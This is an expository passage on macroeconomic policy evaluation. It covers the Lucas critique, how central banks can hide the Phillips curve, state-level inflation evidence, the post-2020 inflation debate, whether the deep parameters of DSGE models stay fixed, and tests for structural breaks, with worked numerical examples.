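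Hyperinflations, in which prices can multiply within months, tend to stop abruptly, as Sargent emphasized in 1982. Hazell and colleagues cite his work to show that unemployment cannot be the main reason they end. A line fitted to American data for 1960 to 1983 implies that each extra point of unemployment lowers inflation by 0.67 points over a year. At that rate, it would take 10 extra points of unemployment for about 150 years to lower inflation from 1,000 percent to zero. A sudden fall in expected inflation, after an abrupt change of policy regime, is a much better explanation.

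The comparison supports Lucas's claim that the effect of a policy depends on whether people believe it will last. It does not show that the United States could have ended 10 percent inflation with as little unemployment. In a hyperinflation, few people will agree to a price or wage that stays fixed for a year, so old contracts probably do less to slow the adjustment.

### How a central bank can hide the curve

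In the decades after Volcker, the relation between unemployment and inflation seemed to weaken. Hazell and colleagues reproduce a calculation by James Stock and Mark Watson in which the estimate falls from 0.67 for 1960 to 1983 to 0.03 for 2000 to early 2019. During the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment rose about as high as it had under Volcker, but inflation fell much less. Many economists concluded that the curve had flattened or disappeared.

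In 2020 Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro gave another explanation, which Vansteenberghe discusses at length. A central bank that does its job well removes the evidence of the curve from the data. Their argument puts inflation on the left of the equation:

inflation = κ × output gap + u

Inflation here is measured as the difference from the central bank's target. The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, κ is the structural slope, and u is a cost shock, such as a jump in oil prices. People expect inflation to be on target, so the expected inflation term is zero.

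The bank steers the output gap with its interest rate. It dislikes inflation that misses the target and output that departs from normal, so it minimizes

inflation² + α × (output gap)²

where α is the weight it puts on output. Substituting the first equation into the second and setting the derivative with respect to the output gap to zero gives

κ × inflation + α × output gap = 0

or

inflation = −(α/κ) × output gap

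Every outcome the bank chooses lies on this line, which slopes downward even though the Phillips curve slopes upward. If consumers go on a spending spree, output and inflation both rise, and the bank can reverse both increases by raising its interest rate. If it does this perfectly, the spree does not show up in the output or inflation data. A cost shock forces the bank to compromise, because lower inflation then requires lower output.

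If κ = 0.5 and α = 0.25, the bank responds to a cost shock of 1 point by letting output fall 1 percent below normal and inflation rise half a point above target. A shock of −2 points gives output 2 percent above normal and inflation 1 point below target. A regression on such data gives a slope of −0.5, although the true slope is +0.5. In McLeay and Tenreyro's numerical example, the regression gives −1/6.

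Real central banks miss some changes in demand. Let C be the variance of the cost shocks and D the variance of the movements in output that the bank fails to offset, and suppose the two are unrelated. With the same κ and α, the regression slope is

0.5 − C / (C + D)

If D is nine times C, as it might be under a bank that pays little attention to demand, the fitted slope is 0.4, close to the true slope of 0.5. If the bank improves until D equals C, the fitted line is flat. In both cases, a boom that the bank left alone would still raise inflation by half a point for each percent of extra output.

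In Lucas's model the relation shifts because people revise what they expect, whereas here people respond to a boom exactly as before and the bank's rule changes which shocks show up in the data. Haavelmo's analyst, who saw prices and interest rates rise together because of the banks' own rule, faced the same problem. The danger for policy is also similar. Officials who take a flat line as proof that booms are harmless may stop offsetting them, and inflation would then rise with each boom by an amount that depends on κ.

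Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found in 2001 that forecasts based on unemployment were no more accurate than assuming that next year's inflation would equal last year's. Vansteenberghe points out that a stable Phillips curve would produce this result if the central bank offset changes in demand. Inaccurate forecasts therefore do not prove that the underlying relation has disappeared, just as Lucas had warned that accurate forecasts do not make a model fit for judging policy.

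This algebra shows that a flat line is compatible with a steep curve, but not that the curve is steep, because McLeay and Tenreyro assume that a Phillips curve exists. To measure κ, an economist needs changes in demand that the central bank did not offset.

### Comparing states

The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it cannot offset a slump in one state while others are booming. In the mid-1980s, for example, Texas went into recession, probably because oil prices had collapsed, while unemployment kept falling in most other states.

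Hazell and colleagues built price indexes for individual US states from the records behind the official consumer price index, covering 1978 to 2018. They focused on things that people buy where they are produced, such as restaurant meals, because a price that a company sets nationally will not respond to local unemployment. They then compared states at the same date, which removes the effect of anything common to all states, including national cost shocks and beliefs about what the Federal Reserve will do in the long run.

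The table gives the estimated fall in a state's yearly inflation, in percentage points, when its unemployment is 1 point higher:

| Method | 1978–1990 | 1991–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Including movements common to all states | 0.449 | 0.009 |
| Using only differences between states | 0.198 | 0.090 |

In the first row, the curve becomes about fifty times flatter. In the second, it becomes about half as steep, and the estimates are so uncertain that even this change could be due to chance. The paper concludes that the curve was already fairly flat in the early 1980s.

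The Phillips curve looked steeper than it was in the early 1980s because long-run inflation expectations were falling while unemployment was high. In Lucas's terms, the change in expectations shifted the curve down, so the slope of a line fitted to those years combines this shift with the effect of unemployment. Hazell and colleagues estimate that the 5-point rise in unemployment lowered inflation by only about 2 points. Long-run expectations fell by about 4 points from 1981 to 1986, which accounts for about two-thirds of the 6-point fall in core inflation.

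The recession may still have been necessary. The paper suggests that Volcker plausibly persuaded the public by letting unemployment rise so far and keeping his job regardless. If so, some of the change in expectations depended on high unemployment. The estimates also fit the early 1980s worse than any other period. Inflation was well above what they predict, and the paper suggests that oil prices and other cost shocks were responsible.

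The second column of the table fits McLeay and Tenreyro's argument. After 1990, including national movements reduces the estimated effect to a tenth of the estimate based on differences between states, as one would expect if the Federal Reserve was offsetting national changes in demand. But the effect between states is still small, so although successful policy may have hidden a curve in the national data, that curve was apparently not very steep.

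The figures in the table could still change with policy, even if firms set prices in the same way. Firms that expect a slump to last cut their prices further today, so each figure includes the effect of the unemployment that firms see coming. If κ now stands for the effect of current unemployment alone, the total effect is

κ / (1 − βρ)

where β is the weight on the next quarter, about 0.99, and ρ is the share of a rise in unemployment that remains after a quarter. If ρ is 0.9, the total effect is about nine times κ. If ρ is 0.5, it is only twice κ. A policy that ends slumps sooner therefore makes the measured curve flatter.

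For this reason Hazell and colleagues also estimate κ itself, at 0.0062 for the full period, and treat it as policy-invariant, meaning it does not change when the policy rule changes. This assumption is probably reasonable for modest policy changes. But κ depends on how often firms revise their prices, and Hazell and colleagues note that American firms did so about 40 percent less often as inflation fell from its early-1980s level. A return to high inflation would probably raise κ again.

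### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

By 2020 many economists thought the curve was nearly flat. The inflation that followed the pandemic made them reconsider. Either the curve was steeper than it had looked, or something other than a strong labor market had pushed prices up. Vansteenberghe surveys the dispute as it stood in October 2026.

Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson proposed a Phillips curve with a kink. It is flat while unemployed workers outnumber job vacancies and steep once vacancies outnumber the unemployed. If they are right, economists could not have found the steep part using data from years of slack, even if the curve never moved, because those data covered only the flat part. This problem differs from Lucas's, and Haavelmo's driver would face it the first time he pressed the pedal further than ever before.

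The evidence for the kink is disputed. Paul Beaudry, Chenyu Hou and Franck Portier called the evidence "very fragile". In data from American metropolitan areas, the kink disappeared when they removed movements common to all areas. In national data, it survived only when they used experts' forecasts to measure expected inflation. They also found that a nearly flat curve still fits the years after 2020 once the equation includes short-run expectations. In 2026, Ricardo Reis found that the kink was smaller than first thought but still there. Giulia Gitti found that the curve does become much steeper when labor markets are tight. That study also compared metropolitan areas, but it used the fact that national changes in an industry affect some cities more than others.

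The disagreement is partly about whose expectations belong in the equation. Households and firms may have expected much more inflation than professional forecasters did. If they did, an economist who uses the professional forecasts will mistake some of the inflation caused by a shift in expectations for the effect of a steep curve. Hazell and colleagues found the same problem in data from the Volcker years.

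Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the inflation to shocks that raised prices for a given level of wages, and found no evidence of a kink in their wage equation. That equation also predicted wages after 2019 reasonably well. Vansteenberghe counts this as a test of whether the relation holds when conditions change, though it covers only a single episode. Faber and Züllig's study of eighteen euro-area countries supports parts of both accounts. They found a markedly steeper curve in tight labor markets but attributed most of the surge in inflation to other causes.

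Economists also disagree about why the curve looked flatter before the pandemic. Marco Del Negro and colleagues concluded that the slope had fallen substantially after 1990. Bergholt, Furlanetto and Vaccaro-Grange found that it had been fairly stable and that the change came mostly from the demand side, where policy operates. Regis Barnichon and Geert Mesters found that the trade-off had weakened mainly because expectations had become firmly anchored, which agrees with the state-level results. In earlier work covering 1969 to 2007, they used surprise changes in monetary policy to isolate movements in demand and found that an extra point of unemployment lowered inflation by 0.42 points, more than conventional methods show.

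Vansteenberghe argues that many of these estimates differ because they measure different things. One describes prices of restaurant meals and similar purchases in one state relative to another, and another describes national prices after an interest rate surprise. He considers the sign of the slope settled, and also its rough size under inflation targeting, as long as the estimates being compared measure the same thing. To judge a new policy rule, a central bank needs an estimate of how slack in the national economy affects national prices over the period in which the bank acts, and that estimate must stay the same under the new rule. According to Vansteenberghe, no current method is meant to provide such an estimate. A bank considering a higher inflation target can learn from past data which way unemployment will move at first, but it needs a model of how people set prices and form expectations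 to work out by how much and for how long.

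## Models built from preferences, technology and expectations, and whether their parameters stay fixed

A structural model answers Lucas's objection by working out people's expectations again whenever the policy changes. One equation is enough to show how.

Suppose the government pays a subsidy every year to whoever owns a certain field. The price of the field then follows

x(t) = a × E[x(t+1)] + m(t)

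Here m(t) is this year's subsidy and x(t) is the price of the field, both measured as differences from their long-run averages. E[x(t+1)] is the price people expect next year, and a is the value today of a dollar next year, say 0.9. A buyer pays the combined value of this year's subsidy and a field to sell next year.

The government's policy rule is

m(t) = ρ × m(t−1) + a random shock

The policy parameter, λ in the general notation, is ρ, the share of any increase that carries over to the next year. Buyers with rational expectations know ρ. When the subsidy is 100 above its average, they expect it to be 100ρ above average next year and 100ρ² the year after. Adding up the discounted payments gives

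x = m × (1 + aρ + a²ρ² + …) = m / (1 − aρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the coefficient on the subsidy is 1.82, so an extra 100 raises the price of the field by 182. If ρ is 0.9, the coefficient is 5.26 and the price rises by 526. An analyst who measured 1.82 under the first rule and kept using it under the second would miss about two-thirds of the effect.

An analyst who knows where the coefficient comes from can avoid the mistake. From the old data, the analyst can estimate ρ, using the relationship between one year's subsidy and the next, and the coefficient c, using the relationship between subsidies and prices. Solving c = 1/(1 − aρ) for a gives (1 − 1/c)/ρ, which is 0.9. The analyst can then calculate c for any new ρ. Here a is a deep parameter, a number describing preferences or technology that is assumed not to change when the policy rule changes. Economists call the link between the coefficient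 in the price equation and the coefficient in the policy rule a cross-equation restriction.

These restrictions can also show that a model is wrong. Suppose the subsidy depends on its values in the last two years, with weights ρ₁ and ρ₂. The price then depends on this year's subsidy and last year's, and the coefficient on last year's must equal aρ₂ times the coefficient on this year's. The data therefore give two estimates of a. If they differ by more than chance can explain, something in the model is wrong.

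### From one price to a whole economy

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent worked out cross-equation restrictions for a broad class of linear models in 1980. Two years later, Hansen and Kenneth Singleton showed how to estimate some deep parameters without solving a model at all. They used the condition under which a household cannot gain by moving a dollar of spending from this year to the next, known as an Euler equation:

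1 = E[β × (1 + r) × (next year's spending / this year's spending)^(−γ)]

The return on savings is r, β measures patience, and γ measures how much households dislike uneven spending. The quantity in brackets will differ from 1 in any actual year, but under rational expectations nothing that households already knew should help predict the difference. The economist looks for the β and γ that come closest to meeting this condition. The method needs no description of the policy rule. But the equation only relates this year's spending to next year's, so predicting the effect of a new policy still requires a complete model.

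Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott built such a model in 1982. In it, a single representative household decides how much to work, consume and invest, while random changes in productivity cause booms and recessions. *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022) describes it as the usual starting point in histories of dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which are now the standard structural models of a whole economy. The name means that people plan over time, random shocks hit the economy, and outcomes in all markets must be consistent with one another. Later models kept the representative household and the aim of separating tastes and technology from policy.

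Kydland and Prescott's model had no role for monetary policy. The New Keynesian models that central banks adopted add firms that change their prices only now and then. The simplest version has three equations:

y(t) = E[y(t+1)] − σ × (i(t) − E[π(t+1)]) + g(t)

π(t) = β × E[π(t+1)] + κ × y(t) + u(t)

i(t) = φ × π(t) + ψ × y(t) + v(t)

Here y is the output gap, π is inflation and i is the central bank's interest rate, all measured as differences from their normal levels. The first equation comes from the household's Euler equation. People put off spending when the interest rate exceeds expected inflation, and the demand shock g covers other reasons to spend. The second is a Phillips curve for firms that look ahead, with a cost shock u. The third is the policy rule, and the policy shock v is a surprise departure from it.

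| Parameter | What it measures | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| σ | How readily households postpone spending when interest rates rise | Preferences |
| β | How much people value the next quarter relative to this one | Preferences |
| κ | How much a larger output gap raises inflation | Derived from preferences, technology and price setting |
| φ, ψ | How strongly the central bank responds to inflation and to output | Policy rule |

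The slope κ usually rests on an assumption that Guillermo Calvo introduced in 1983. Each quarter, every firm has the same fixed chance, h, of having to keep its old price. This gives

κ = ω × (1 − h)(1 − βh) / h

where ω measures how quickly firms' costs rise with output. If h is 0.75, a price lasts four quarters on average. If h is 0.5, it lasts two quarters and κ is about six times as large.

### Replacing the rule

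To evaluate a new policy rule, an economist estimates the deep parameters on data from the old regime, replaces the rule parameters φ and ψ, solves the model again and compares the results. Pesaran and Smith (2017), in *Tests of Policy Interventions in DSGE Models*, define a policy intervention as a change in the rule's parameters.

For example, let β be 0.99, σ be 1, κ be 0.1 and ψ be 0. A demand shock of 1 percent arrives, and half of it persists from each quarter to the next. Under the old rule φ is 1.5, and the central bank is thinking of raising it to 3. In the quarter when the shock arrives, inflation and the output gap rise by the following amounts:

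| | Inflation | Output gap |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| New rule, with expectations as they were under the old one | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| New rule, with the model solved again | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The middle row shows the mistake Lucas described. It leaves out more than half of the fall in inflation, because households and firms that understand the new rule expect a milder boom, so they spend less and raise prices less from the start.

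By the time Schorfheide (2011) reviewed the field in *Estimation and Evaluation of DSGE Models*, central banks around the world were using these models for forecasting and policy analysis. Reports from the central banks of Israel, Switzerland and Chile presented them as a way to avoid the Lucas critique. But the calculation above works only if β, σ and κ stay the same when φ doubles.

### Why deep parameters can move

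Cogley (2008) observed in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"* that Lucas showed the older models were not structural, but did not show that DSGE models are. Suppose a very long record has one policy change in the middle. If a model describes the economy correctly, its estimates of preferences and technology will approach the true values in both halves. If the model is wrong in some respect, its estimates will approach whatever values make it fit best. A new policy changes the data, so the best-fitting values change too, and there is no reason to expect only those in the policy rule to change.

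Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, give an example that doesn't involve policy. People in an imaginary economy live for two periods, working in the first and living on their savings in the second. If an economist fits a model with one household that lives forever to this economy, the estimate of that household's patience changes with the mix of young and old people, even though nobody's patience has changed.

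Technology can also respond to policy. Most DSGE models assume a fixed relation between the capital and labor that firms use and the output they get. If a payroll tax makes workers more expensive, engineers have a reason to design machines that need fewer of them, and in time the relation changes. Leonid Hurwicz pointed out in 1962 that whether a relation counts as structural depends on the changes being considered. A technology parameter that is safe to use for studying a quarter-point rise in interest rates may be useless for studying fifty years of higher payroll taxes.

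Glasner (2015), in *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique*, makes a more sweeping objection. Economists estimate deep parameters by assuming that people's plans fit together in equilibrium. If the plans fitted together better in the sample period than they do later, forecasts based on those estimates will be wrong. This is a fair warning, but economists can't tell from it how large the errors are. To find out, they have to fit the models under different policies and see how much the parameters change.

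### Prices that change more often when inflation is high

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez fitted a medium-sized DSGE model to American data on output, hours worked, consumer prices, the Federal Reserve's interest rate and the relative price of investment goods, covering 184 quarters from 1955 to 2000. They first held every parameter fixed and estimated that firms had a 0.91 chance each quarter of not reconsidering their price, so firms reconsidered it about once every 11 quarters. In between, the model's firms raised prices automatically by a fraction of past inflation, a practice called indexation.

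Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez then let one parameter at a time drift, and assumed that people in the model knew about the drift and took it into account. The Federal Reserve's response to inflation, φ, was only slightly above 1 for most of the 1950s and 1960s. It rose steeply after Volcker's appointment and reached 6 in one quarter. The pricing parameters also drifted, with firms reconsidering prices more often as inflation climbed in the late 1960s and 1970s, and less often as it fell in the 1980s and 1990s. Wages followed a similar pattern, though less clearly. The two economists concluded that the fixed chance of resetting a price in Calvo's assumption is not a deep parameter.

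Cogley objected that the one-at-a-time method could not support this conclusion because it held the policy rule constant whenever it let the pricing parameters drift. If Volcker's policy made bursts of inflation fade sooner, a model with a fixed policy rule would have to account for the shorter bursts some other way, such as through a drop in indexation. The estimated pricing behavior would then change even if firms' actual behavior had not. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez acknowledged related problems, including the small sample and the absence of energy prices from the model. Letting everything drift at once was beyond the computing methods of the time.

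Cogley and Argia Sbordone first estimated equations for inflation and firms' costs with coefficients that could change from quarter to quarter. They then picked five years from different stages of postwar monetary history and looked for a single set of pricing parameters that satisfied the cross-equation restrictions in all five. Their best estimate was a 0.60 chance that a firm keeps its price for a quarter, with no indexation. That implies a median price duration of 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months that Mark Bils and Peter Klenow had found in records of individual prices. The model's inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the unrestricted equations. Cogley and Sbordone let long-run inflation drift, which changes the slope of the Phillips curve even if firms reset prices as often as before.

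This is good evidence that a constant h can describe postwar America fairly well, but it does not show that h was constant. Hazell and colleagues noted a drop in the frequency of price changes, which comes from price records and does not depend on a DSGE model. The drift that Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez found was therefore probably partly real, although their method may exaggerate it.

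The assumption becomes implausible at higher inflation. With h at 0.75, one firm in ten keeps the same price for two years. When inflation is 2 percent, such a firm's price ends up about 4 percent behind other prices. When prices double every year, it ends up at a quarter of what it should be, and no firm would wait that long to change it.

State-dependent pricing drops the fixed chance. Changing a price costs the firm something, and the firm does it when its price has moved far enough from the ideal one. Suppose the cost of a change is fixed, the loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error, and inflation is the only reason to change. The best time between changes is then proportional to

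inflation^(−2/3)

A firm that changes its price once a year at 2 percent inflation would do so every three months at 16 percent. An economist modeling the firm treats the cost of changing a price as the deep parameter and recalculates how often the firm changes its price under each policy.

Firms also change prices because their own costs or customers change. At low inflation these reasons dominate, so the frequency of price changes hardly depends on policy. Klenow and Oleksiy Kryvtsov found that between 1988 and 2003, the size of price changes, rather than their number, accounted for 95 percent of the monthly variation in American inflation. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez replied that inflation was low throughout those years, so the data could not show what firms do when it is high. A fixed h is a reasonable shortcut for comparing inflation targets of 2 and 3 percent, but not for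 studying a country where inflation might reach 50 percent. Letting h vary makes the model harder to solve, because it must track how far each firm's price has drifted from its ideal.

### One household standing in for millions

The tastes of a representative household may change even if every person's tastes stay fixed. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, tested this in a simulated economy whose true workings they knew. Its households all have the same preferences but differ in productivity and savings. They can borrow only a limited amount, and each quarter they either work full time or not at all. The spread of earnings and wealth roughly matches that of the United States, except for the extreme wealth at the top.

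Chang and colleagues simulated this economy under the American tax system of 1984, with a tax of 29 percent on wages and 35 percent on income from capital. They fitted a standard model with one household to the summed results. They then changed the taxes, simulated again with the same random shocks, and refitted the model.

The estimated elasticity of labor supply changed the most. This is roughly the percentage by which hours rise when the wage is temporarily 1 percent higher. The estimate was 2.14 under the 1984 system, 1.44 after a cut in the wage tax to 22 percent, and 3.58 when transfers to households rose from 36 to 50 percent of government spending. The corresponding elasticity in each simulated household's preferences stayed at 0.4. Because people work full time or not at all, the response of total hours depends on how many are close to indifferent between the two. After the wage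 tax cut, 64 percent of households work instead of 60 percent, and fewer of the rest are close to taking a job.

Chang and colleagues also checked how well the model would have predicted each reform's effects, using 50 years of data from the old tax system. The table shows the predictions as 90 percent intervals. Welfare is the permanent percentage change in consumption that households would value as much as the reform.

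| Reform | Hours, actual | Hours, predicted | Welfare, actual | Welfare, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage tax cut to 22% | +6.1 | +3.0 to +3.2 | +4.5 | +6.6 to +6.7 |
| Capital tax raised to 47% | −0.2 | −0.3 | −2.6 | −3.5 to −3.3 |
| Transfers raised to 50% of spending | −5.5 | −3.2 to −3.0 | +5.8 | +3.1 to +3.2 |
| Return to the taxes and transfers of 1960 | +9.4 | +5.2 to +5.5 | −3.1 | +0.2 to +0.4 |

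The model is most accurate for the capital tax, which barely changes who works. It ranks the wage tax cut above higher transfers, although the transfers do more good, and it gets the direction wrong for the system of 1960. Its intervals are too narrow because they account for imprecise estimates but not for the possibility that the reform changes the parameters.

The economist could not have detected the problem from the old data. The one-household model fitted the simulated data better than a flexible statistical model with no economic theory in it. It did so partly by attributing more than a third of the movement in hours worked to changes in taste, although tastes in the simulated economy never changed. Economists who fit such models to American data also find large taste shocks, and some interpret them as real causes of recessions.

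The result depends on the choices available to the simulated households. When Chang and colleagues let them choose any number of hours, the estimated elasticity stayed between 0.37 and 0.38 under the tax systems they compared. How large the problem is in a real country therefore depends on how many people face an all-or-nothing choice about work and how easily they can borrow. The most direct remedy is to model those differences between households. Where this is too hard, Chang and colleagues suggest allowing for shifts in the parameters when calculating the intervals. In their trial, the wider intervals contained the true effects on output and consumption but still excluded those on hours and welfare.

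### Bad parameters and good advice

A model's parameters can shift a great deal when policy changes without making the policies chosen with it much worse. In *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?*, Cogley and Yagihashi (2011) simulated an economy in which firms pay a cost to change prices. The central bank's model instead uses Calvo's assumption that each firm has a fixed chance of changing its price in any period, so the model's Phillips curve is wrong. They generated data under two monetary policies that imitated the change under Volcker, and fitted the bank's model to each set of data. The estimates of preferences and technology shifted, but policies chosen with the wrong model still produced good results in the simulated economy.

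A later paper with the same main title, by Yagihashi (2011), measures the effect of a different error. The bank's model leaves out the fact that indebted borrowers pay more for credit, an omission that became a common complaint about DSGE models after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. When the bank raises its inflation target from 2 to 5 percent, its estimates of households' risk aversion and labor supply change considerably. Yet this instability adds only 2 percent to the welfare loss, compared with the 8 percent that the bank expected from the higher inflation itself. The model also ranks the alternative policies correctly. A bank that knew the true model could have cut the loss by another 10 percent, so in this case leaving out credit did more harm than the changes in the parameters.

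These results are compatible with those of Chang and colleagues. In these experiments, central banks chose how strongly to respond to inflation, and many reasonable choices may give nearly the same result. The tax reforms changed who works, which the one-household model could not represent. Yagihashi remarks that how much unstable parameters matter depends on the context, so an economist has to check for each kind of policy. Some tests on real data have even found forward-looking equations less stable than the older kind.

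### Rules that people expect to change

In the usual calculation, the policy rule changes once, without anyone expecting it, and everyone then believes the change is permanent. Christopher Sims, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Glasner's post, accepted that this could be a useful simplification for some questions, but he thought it inconsistent to treat all real policy changes this way. His objection is close to that of Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon, that people with rational expectations would have seen some chance of a new rule.

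The subsidy example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the government alternates between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, with a 10 percent chance of switching each year, and buyers know it. The coefficient on the subsidy is then 2.23 under the first rule and 4.06 under the second, instead of 1.82 and 5.26. An analyst who observes only the first regime and believes that buyers consider it permanent will calculate

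a = (1 − 1/2.23) / 0.5 = 1.10

This would mean that people value a dollar next year more than a dollar today. With that estimate, the predicted coefficient for the second rule is well over 100. The forecast is badly wrong because a mistake about what people expect of the government led to a wrong estimate of a deep parameter.

One reply is to include the switching in the model. Troy Davig and Eric Leeper studied economies in which monetary policy switches between regimes with known probabilities. Another is to model the policymaker, as Grossman proposed. In work that Sargent began in 1999, the government repeatedly estimates a Phillips curve and sets inflation according to the latest estimate, so its changing beliefs explain the changes in policy.

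This work makes past policy easier to understand, but if a model already predicts what the government will do, economists have nothing left to recommend. In practice, they treat the official they are advising as free to choose and assume the public has some view of what officials usually do. Sims complained in *Monetary Policy Models* that the critique had led many economists to consider only the choice of rules, as though they had nothing useful to say about a central bank's monthly decisions. Most of those decisions leave the rule as it is and may not change people's expectations much.

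### Parameters that the data cannot pin down

If the old subsidy hardly persisted, with ρ at 0.05, the coefficient on the subsidy is 1.047 when a is 0.9 and 1.042 when a is 0.8. With any noise in the price of the field, an analyst would need an enormous amount of data to tell the two apart. But the value of a matters much more if the government moves to ρ = 0.9, because the coefficient becomes 5.26 when a is 0.9 and 3.57 when a is 0.8.

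This is a failure of identification. According to Vansteenberghe, Fabio Canova and Luca Sala reported in 2009 that such failures are widespread in DSGE models. Different parameter values can imply exactly or nearly the same data. Frank Kleibergen and Sophocles Mavroeidis found that a confidence interval for the price-stickiness parameter in the New Keynesian Phillips curve has no upper limit when it is designed to stay valid despite this problem.

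More data may not help much in estimating these models' parameters. *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* simulates a widely used DSGE model and then tries to recover its parameters from the simulated data. The estimates remain poor even with centuries' worth of observations. The paper also swaps the labels on real data, so that the model might receive hours worked in place of inflation. The fit is often only slightly worse, and in many cases it improves.

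John Cochrane showed in 2011 that the policy rule itself can be impossible to identify. In a stripped-down version of his argument, the interest rate always equals expected inflation, and the central bank follows

i(t) = φ × π(t) + v(t)

where a share ρ of the policy shock v persists each quarter. If φ is greater than 1, only one path for inflation does not explode, and economists assume that people expect that path:

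π(t) = −v(t) / (φ − ρ)

Expected inflation next quarter is then ρ × π(t), and since the interest rate equals expected inflation,

i(t) = ρ × π(t)

A regression of the interest rate on inflation therefore estimates ρ. If ρ is 0.7, the estimate is 0.7 whether the bank's true response is 1.5 or 3. In this model, the bank's strong response rules out paths on which inflation runs away. Those paths never occur, so they do not appear in the data.

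An economist can still estimate φ by making further assumptions, such as that policy shocks do not persist, but the estimate is only as reliable as those assumptions. Economists also commonly use evidence from outside the model, such as records of how long prices stay unchanged. This is sensible when the evidence is good, but the final estimate may just repeat it. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez fixed four of their parameters in advance, two of them because the data would have contained little information about them.

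Not every unidentified parameter matters, as Marschak's maxim implies. If the government is considering only values of ρ up to 0.1, the analyst can predict the price of the field well even if unsure about a. When the uncertain parameter matters, the analyst can calculate the new policy's effect for every value that fits the data and report the whole range.

### People who learn slowly

Rational expectations require people to know the new rule and what it implies for the whole economy. Suppose that buyers of the field instead have to work out ρ from experience. The government raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, and each year their estimate moves a fifth of the way toward the new value. The coefficient on the subsidy then rises gradually:

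| Years since the change | What buyers believe ρ to be | Coefficient on the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 4.37 |
| Eventually | 0.90 | 5.26 |

For the first six years, the old coefficient is closer to the truth than the one calculated with rational expectations. An adviser interested in the next two years might do better with the model that Lucas criticized, while one designing a permanent program should prefer the structural model. To predict the years in between, an adviser needs to know how fast people learn.

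How fast people learn may depend on policy. They probably pay more attention to a dramatic announcement, or to inflation of 10 percent, than to a small change in a quiet year. Economists can avoid some guesswork by using surveys of what people expect, but the surveys record expectations under past policies. Economists still need a theory of how people form expectations to predict them under a new rule.

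In *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, Cai (2025) replaced rational expectations with survey forecasts in models of household spending. With this change, models with many different households reproduced the slow response of American consumption to shocks. The forecasters tended to expect current conditions to continue, so they reacted too little at first and too much later.

Cai's theory explains this as a mistake about cause and effect. Suppose some households briefly spend more. Their spending becomes other people's income, and those people spend more in turn. Everyone sees incomes rise but underestimates how much of the rise comes from this chain of spending. They conclude that the original change was larger or more lasting than it was, and increase their own spending. Incomes rise further, which seems to confirm their belief. The effect is strongest where households spend a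 large part of any extra income.

Cai then compared two interest rate rules, one that responds promptly to a change in demand and one that responds gradually. The two are set up to stabilize output equally well under rational expectations, where the gradual rule works because people foresee the later rate increases and cut their spending in advance. With limited learning, people see only a small response at first and conclude that the central bank is doing little. Their expectations drift further from normal, and the gradual rule stabilizes output less well than the prompt one. To choose between the two rules, even a central bank that knew every household's preferences exactly would also need to know how people learn.

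## Tests of how far policy changes have shifted estimated relations

Lucas showed that coefficients can change with policy, but measuring how much they have changed requires data. Economists have tested this in much the same way since the late 1970s. They look for a date when a government or central bank changed its policy rule, then check whether the equations describing households and firms changed at the same time.

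In the earlier example of the field, the government raises ρ, the share of a subsidy increase that carries over to the next year, from 0.5 to 0.9. An economist who relates each year's subsidy to the previous year's will find a break. If buyers understand the new rule, the coefficient linking the subsidy to the price of the field should also rise, from 1.82 to 5.26. If it stays at 1.82, buyers probably aren't forming expectations the way Lucas assumed. But if the government never changed its rule, the price equation should stay the same whether or not Lucas was right, so the data can't show whether he was.

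### Two ways to test for a break

The usual tool is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. It compares one equation for the whole period with separate equations for the years before and after the suspected break. Let S be the sum of squared errors from the single equation, and S₁ and S₂ the sums from the separate ones. With n observations and k coefficients in each equation, the test statistic is

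[(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

Two equations always fit at least as well as one, so economists test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Suppose there are 240 quarters and 4 coefficients in each equation, and the squared errors from the separate equations sum to 240. If the squared errors from the single equation sum to 246, the test statistic is 1.45, and if they sum to 260, it is 4.83. At the 5 percent level, an economist rejects stability when the statistic exceeds about 2.4.

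At the 5 percent significance level, a test for a break gives a false alarm in 5 percent of samples in which nothing changed. Its power is the share of samples with a real break in which it detects that break. Power is low when the break is small, the data are noisy or the sample is short.

In 1983, Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard named the property that a policy model needs "super exogeneity". A policy variable is super exogenous for an equation's coefficients if economists can estimate them without modeling how the government sets the variable, and if the coefficients stay the same when the government starts setting it differently. Carlo Favero and Hendry used this idea to test the Lucas critique in 1992. Farmer (2002) explains in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?* that they found a break in the process that governed the British money supply, but that a single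 equation for money demand, which included expected inflation, fitted the whole period. Favero and Hendry concluded that people's expectations were not rational.

Farmer objected that the result does not rule out rational expectations. The equation for the field can be rearranged to give next year's expected price:

E[x(t+1)] = (x(t) − m(t)) / a

An economist who relates next year's price to this year's price and subsidy could then find the coefficients 1/a and −1/a, which do not depend on ρ. When a is below 1, all but one of the price paths that satisfy this equation explode, and on the remaining path the price depends on ρ. In some models the equivalent of a is large enough that none of the paths explode. Any of them is then consistent with rational expectations, and the equation can stay the same when the policy rule changes. Another explanation is that people learn a new rule only slowly.

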